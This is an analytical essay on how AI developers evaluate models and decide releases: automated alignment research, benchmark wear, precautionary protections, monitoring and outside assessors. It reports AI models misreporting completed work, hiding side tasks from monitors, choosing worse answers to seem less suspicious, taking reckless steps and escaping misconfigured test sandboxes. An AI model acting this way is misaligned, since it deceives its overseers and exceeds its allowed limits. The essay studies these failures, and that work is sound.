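Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

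This is an impressive result for so little data. Anthropic's summary calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should because the two jobs differ greatly in scope. Sonnet 5's task was to improve its score on that audit, while Anthropic's production training has to deal with many faults that the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

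Two further experiments, on open-weight models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, showed how much reported results depend on the checks applied alongside a score. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, using Petri to measure ten kinds of harm together. On the smaller model, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring version, which got 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model and more than doubled their reported success.

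### Whether evaluation is becoming the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. In its summary, Anthropic says more cautiously that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck. The cautious version fits the evidence better. The researchers chose a problem with a single objective score, so the study shows that proposing and executing ideas takes little effort once a good score exists, but not how hard it would be to create one for the many alignment problems that lack it.

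The August study gives more direct support. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of that benchmark's gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their methods did well on that benchmark but made almost no difference on average to the others. More searching against the same benchmark wouldn't have helped much, but adding benchmarks apparently did.

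Chen and colleagues also took methods from different points on two of the leaderboards and audited each one with Petri, where lower scores are safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half. For deception, the top method did no better in the audit than the middle one, although its benchmark score was much higher. One possible explanation is that the benchmarks could not guide any further improvement, in which case better ones would help. Another is that the small models were already close to the safest behaviour they could learn in 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell.

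*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a deeper problem with handing this work to agents. If developers train research agents to win human approval, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes across their studies. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise.

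Checking the agents already takes a lot of human time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also frequently misunderstood the purpose of a task when its score only roughly measured that purpose.

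Agents might relieve the bottleneck by improving evaluations, as *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that attempts this. An agent specifies what to measure, develops several ways to measure it, builds the tasks and has other agents attempt them. A language model then judges whether the benchmark measures what it should. This could make benchmarks much cheaper to build, but people would still need a way to check whether the model's judgments are correct.

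The bottleneck can also be fixing faults rather than finding them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight, while the company changed its production system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company lacked repairs rather than information, although the paper notes that a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the constraint, more testing would mostly have lengthened the list of known faults.

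### What the work costs

The published costs of these studies don't allow a fair comparison between evaluation and training. The April experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. In August, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding GPUs, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in model use, and a human researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200.

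These figures cover the search for training methods but leave out the cost of the benchmarks, most of which other researchers had already built. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten faults, that comes to about 2,000 to 3,000 items. If each item took two minutes and the reviewers earned $150 an hour, checking the benchmarks would have cost $10,000 to $15,000, compared with at most $9,600 for the agents' model use across all ten faults. This rough estimate suggests that measurement can be a large part of the total cost even when somebody else has built the tests.

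Comparing whole companies would require budgets and staff numbers that separate evaluation from safety training. These would be hard to separate because some work serves both. An automated judge that grades K's answers for a safety report can also supply the reward in K's next round of reinforcement learning, and failures that testers collect can become training data.

### How training wears out a test

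This overlap makes evaluations more valuable, because one good test can serve both purposes. But a test becomes less informative about a model once developers have used it to train that model.

Suppose K gives harmful responses to 2% of requests. Half of these are of a kind that the developer's test detects and half are of a kind that it misses, so the test measures a failure rate of 1%. The developer then trains K on the test's results. This removes 90% of the detectable failures and, because the training partly generalises, 10% of the others. K's true failure rate halves to 1%, but the test now measures 0.1%, so it understates the true rate tenfold rather than twofold.

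A developer can make a test less reliable without training on its questions. Using the scores only to choose between finished models still favours models that suit the test's particular flaws. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. A score on such data is no longer an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen method is.

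Chen and colleagues managed this problem by using different tests for different purposes. The agents tried to improve scores on one group of benchmarks. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then checked the result with Petri, which they had not used to make the choice. But in the experiment with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

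K's developer should therefore budget for replacing tests, just as it budgets for computing. It should keep at least one good test out of training and selection until shortly before the release decision. If K fails that test and the developer uses the failures to retrain K, the developer will need another test to find out whether the retraining worked.

### When each investment wins

Training is the better use of effort when the developer already knows about a fault and can measure it well enough to see whether a fix works. For example, even an imperfect judge can detect a large drop in deception in coding reports. Training is also better when evaluations produce findings faster than staff can act on them, or when customers already use the model and will keep using it whatever the next test shows.

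The next unit of effort belongs in evaluation when the developer can't tell good training methods from bad ones, or when agents are searching through hundreds of methods and some high scores may come from gaming the evaluation. It also belongs there when the model is probably safe but a mistake would do such severe harm that the current tests can't justify release. In that case the developer needs to greatly reduce the miss rate, and making a reliable test slightly more precise won't do that.

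A release decision depends on the prior odds of danger multiplied by the miss rate, so the developer should choose the project that reduces this product more for the same money. If $1 million could either cut K's miss rate from 20% to 10% or cut the prior probability that K is dangerous from 10% to 8%, the money should go to evaluation. If the tests all share a blind spot and another test would only cut the miss rate from 5.8% to 5.2%, the same reduction in the prior would lower the product by about twice as much.

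When L is 200, K's developer needs to reduce this product by a factor of about 4.7, and one project may not be enough. The developer could also reduce the possible loss. Suppose limiting K to vetted customers halved the gain from release but cut the loss from 200 to 10. Release after a pass would then be worth 0.23 with the current test and model.

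## What developers and regulators do when tests are inconclusive

Developers often have to decide how to handle a model before their tests have settled whether it is dangerous. They can treat it as dangerous and add protections, treat it as safe, or wait. They have usually added protections when they were unsure what a model could do. Doubts about how a model behaves have been harder to address, because filters and customer checks do little to stop a model that misbehaves on its own.

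### Adding protections without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, as it had for earlier models. In one test of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was over the threshold, but it adopted stricter protections as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

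OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model except where that work met stricter controls. The evidence it later published was mixed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected it had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. On a version with newer flaws, Astra did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on its fully hardened targets. OpenAI rated Astra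 Critical anyway and restricted access to its full hacking abilities.

In each of these cases, the developer acted as if the worse possibility were true. These cases do not show whether the precautions were necessary, because a model that causes no harm with strong protections might also have caused none without them.

### What each default costs

Let p be the probability, after testing, that Model K is dangerous. As before, releasing K gains 1 if it is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth nothing. Suppose extra protections cost a tenth of the benefit, because they block some legitimate requests, but prevent 90% of the harm:

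value without protections = (1 − p) − pL

value with protections = 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1pL

The best choice then depends on p as follows:

| Best choice | L = 20 | L = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release without extra protections | p below 0.55% | p below 0.055% |
| Release with extra protections | 0.55% to 31% | 0.055% to 4.3% |
| Hold back | p above 31% | p above 4.3% |

When L is 20, the developer should add protections whether p is 1% or 30%, so it can make a good decision with very rough tests. This is the best argument for what Anthropic did with Opus 4. Treating K as safe makes sense only if p is tiny, and inconclusive tests can't show that it is.

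The calculation assumes a figure for how much harm the protections prevent, and the developer has to measure that too. If they prevent only half the harm, K is worth releasing with protections only when p is below about 8% for L = 20, or 0.9% for L = 200.

Delaying a release also has a drawback: customers go without the model, as do people who could use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic cited defensive cybersecurity as its main reason for giving some outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview despite the risks. A delay is most useful if the developer learns something during it, for instance by running a better test or checking whether retraining worked.

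### What Anthropic's new policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, originally required stronger protections when a model crossed certain capability thresholds. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 in February 2026, it said these thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation wasn't advanced enough to settle whether a model had crossed one.

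In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed the quick tests so easily that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more capable models are available by the time such studies finish.

Version 3.0 relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic presents its case for how dangerous its models are overall, and on roadmaps for improving safety. It also drops an earlier pledge to pause development if protections were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

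In a written argument, developers can describe uncertainty that a yes-or-no threshold would leave out, but outsiders have less idea in advance of what result would stop a release. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to hugobowne's online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic limited the release because of the model's hacking ability, though the policy didn't require it to.

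### Would the assessment have caught a misaligned model?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is unusually explicit about how its assessment of Mythos Preview could be wrong. It considers whether the model might do serious harm inside the company on its own initiative, for example by undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. For this to happen, the model would have to attempt it and get past monitoring and security.

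Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had lasting misaligned goals. This could mean that the model had none, that it hid them, or that no test created the conditions that would bring them out.

Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview hid anything, mainly because the model is bad at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when its written reasoning was long, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. It also couldn't reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that the model couldn't have hidden a misaligned goal from so many different tests.

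A model with something to hide might fail these tests deliberately. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks changed plausibly from one generation to the next, which would be hard to fake. But it found one case where Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers and picked a worse one to look less suspicious. A technical error had also let the scoring code see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to control what it writes in its reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it did.

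The other possibility, that no test triggered the problem, is harder to rule out. To address it, Anthropic relies on its employees' use of the model for real work, which covers many situations where misbehaviour would matter. It also tests its audits on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. The audits did well in earlier exercises, although in one a fully automated version found only 7 of 10 planted quirks. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed the misaligned model.

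That model misbehaved only in circumstances that neither the audit nor employees' normal work produced. Anthropic points out that a real model with the same fault would do no harm until people used it differently, and that the company's monitoring did catch the planted model's bad behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to use Mythos Preview in April, but a weaker one for later decisions, because companies keep giving their models new tools and new kinds of work.

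The report lists 21 factors that reduce the risk from six routes to serious harm. Anthropic rates 11 of them moderate, 10 weak and none strong, but still concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Several modest protections can together provide strong protection, but they may all fail for the same reason, as tests can. For example, a model that could reason without writing its thoughts down might weaken the audit, the training monitor and the usage monitor at once.

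The report doesn't put numbers on "moderate confidence" or "very low", so readers can't check whether one justifies the other. But it is more useful than a simple statement that the model passed, because it identifies which of its assumptions are likely to weaken in more capable models.

### What 24 hours of testing missed

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of checks. The team audited the model's behaviour, tried to get it to steal its own weights, and replayed a week of real coding requests. It found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

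The testing revealed some problems, including the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps it hadn't. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only after employees started using the model. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. The company later acknowledged that when it first deployed the model internally, it hadn't known how much risk the model posed.

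Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The automated auditor was poor at imitating very long tasks, where the worst problems arose. Only a small group of testers had access, which limited the variety of situations they tried, and the deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, so testers would probably have needed at least 30,000 completions resembling real use to see one.

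Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to what it learned from employees' use, and says the final version is greatly improved. To avoid training to the test, it wrote the new training tasks without checking them against any evaluation. It plans to repeat the 24-hour check for future models, with practice runs and more tests inside the tools employees use. The check seems worth keeping to catch obvious dangers, but a pass is weak evidence of how a model will behave on a task that lasts all day.

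### When the test does the damage

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI was using models without their usual guardrails, including an unreleased one. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also found incidents of its models exceeding a test's intended limits.

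These failures have a common cause. Testers weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a hacking test may be more dangerous than ordinary use of the model. If the test environment has a fault, a capable model may find it. Anthropic had warned in April that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured.

The incidents also interrupted the collection of evidence. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. This pause covered evaluations of its most capable models as well as training.

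Stopping was sensible, since another test might have harmed outsiders, but it left the developers with less information about the abilities that worried them most. If K's developer stops testing K's hacking ability for a month while continuing to train K in other ways, its latest result will be for an older version of K. Developers therefore need secure test environments to measure these abilities as well as to protect outsiders.

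Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of failures during testing that the test scores had not reflected.

### Holding a model back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of poor test results on its behaviour, including deception. Press reports don't say how often the model misbehaved or whether the tests overstated the problem. Limiting the model to vetted customers wouldn't have solved the deception problem, because even an honest customer can't easily stop a model from deceiving them.

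OpenAI later released the two GPT-6.2 models, even though both models omitted known obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This may be consistent with its decision about GPT-6.1, which had other faults and may have been much worse. But OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and none for deception, so outsiders have no published limit against which to check either decision.

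OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the foundation that controls the company, can also delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, its requests for more data had held up other releases, and nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the committee will act on incomplete evidence, but little is known about which models it delayed or why.

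### Who checks the evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

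| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publishing on internal-only models |
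| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's project bears most directly on whether OpenAI's tests can be trusted. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will see selected evaluations, many past transcripts and the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce controls its own report and will list every access request that OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full report.

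The agreements also restrict what assessors can publish about released models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by thezvi. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. This lets readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look.

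Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

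Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had promised and of limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it explained what evidence was missing.

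Even with more access and independence, outside assessors would need enough time and good methods to produce a reliable assessment. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

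### What the rules require of a test

Laws and official standards differ in whether they require a developer to run a test, describe it or show that it is any good:

| Rule | What developers must do | What it says about test quality |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it evaluate their models for systemic risks, usually with some outside evaluators | Tests should be valid and reproducible, with elicitation strong enough to match realistic attackers |
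| US federal guidance on benchmarks | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Advice on choosing benchmarks, recording the set-up and reporting uncertainty |
| California's SB 53 | Publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No minimum standard |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish similar information | No minimum standard yet, but the state regulator can add rules |
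| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety plan | Only what the plan itself promises |

The EU code comes closest to addressing the errors that matter for a readiness decision. Under the code, developers are expected to provide evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to and that testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. But the code doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so developers and regulators still have to judge when the evidence is good enough.

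In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Because it concerns automated benchmarks, it is less useful for tests in which experts attack a model or for long trials of a model at work.

State laws mostly concern disclosure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, quoted in Transformer, says nothing in them requires safety practices to meet a minimum standard. In California, a single science adviser reviews the private summaries, and the state can't use them to order a company to change its practices. According to a legal commentator quoted in the same article, even the Hugging Face break-in apparently wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three state laws.

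The Illinois law goes further by requiring audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the requirement will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish summaries of the audits. But suppose K's developer promises in its plan to test K for hacking ability and then uses a weak harness. If the plan didn't specify the harness, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had kept its promise, even if the test missed most of what K could do.

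Auditors could ask harder questions if developers gave them more information. AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need secure access to non-public information. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind's staff couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. This keeps a developer from training on the prompts, so they can remain informative for longer.
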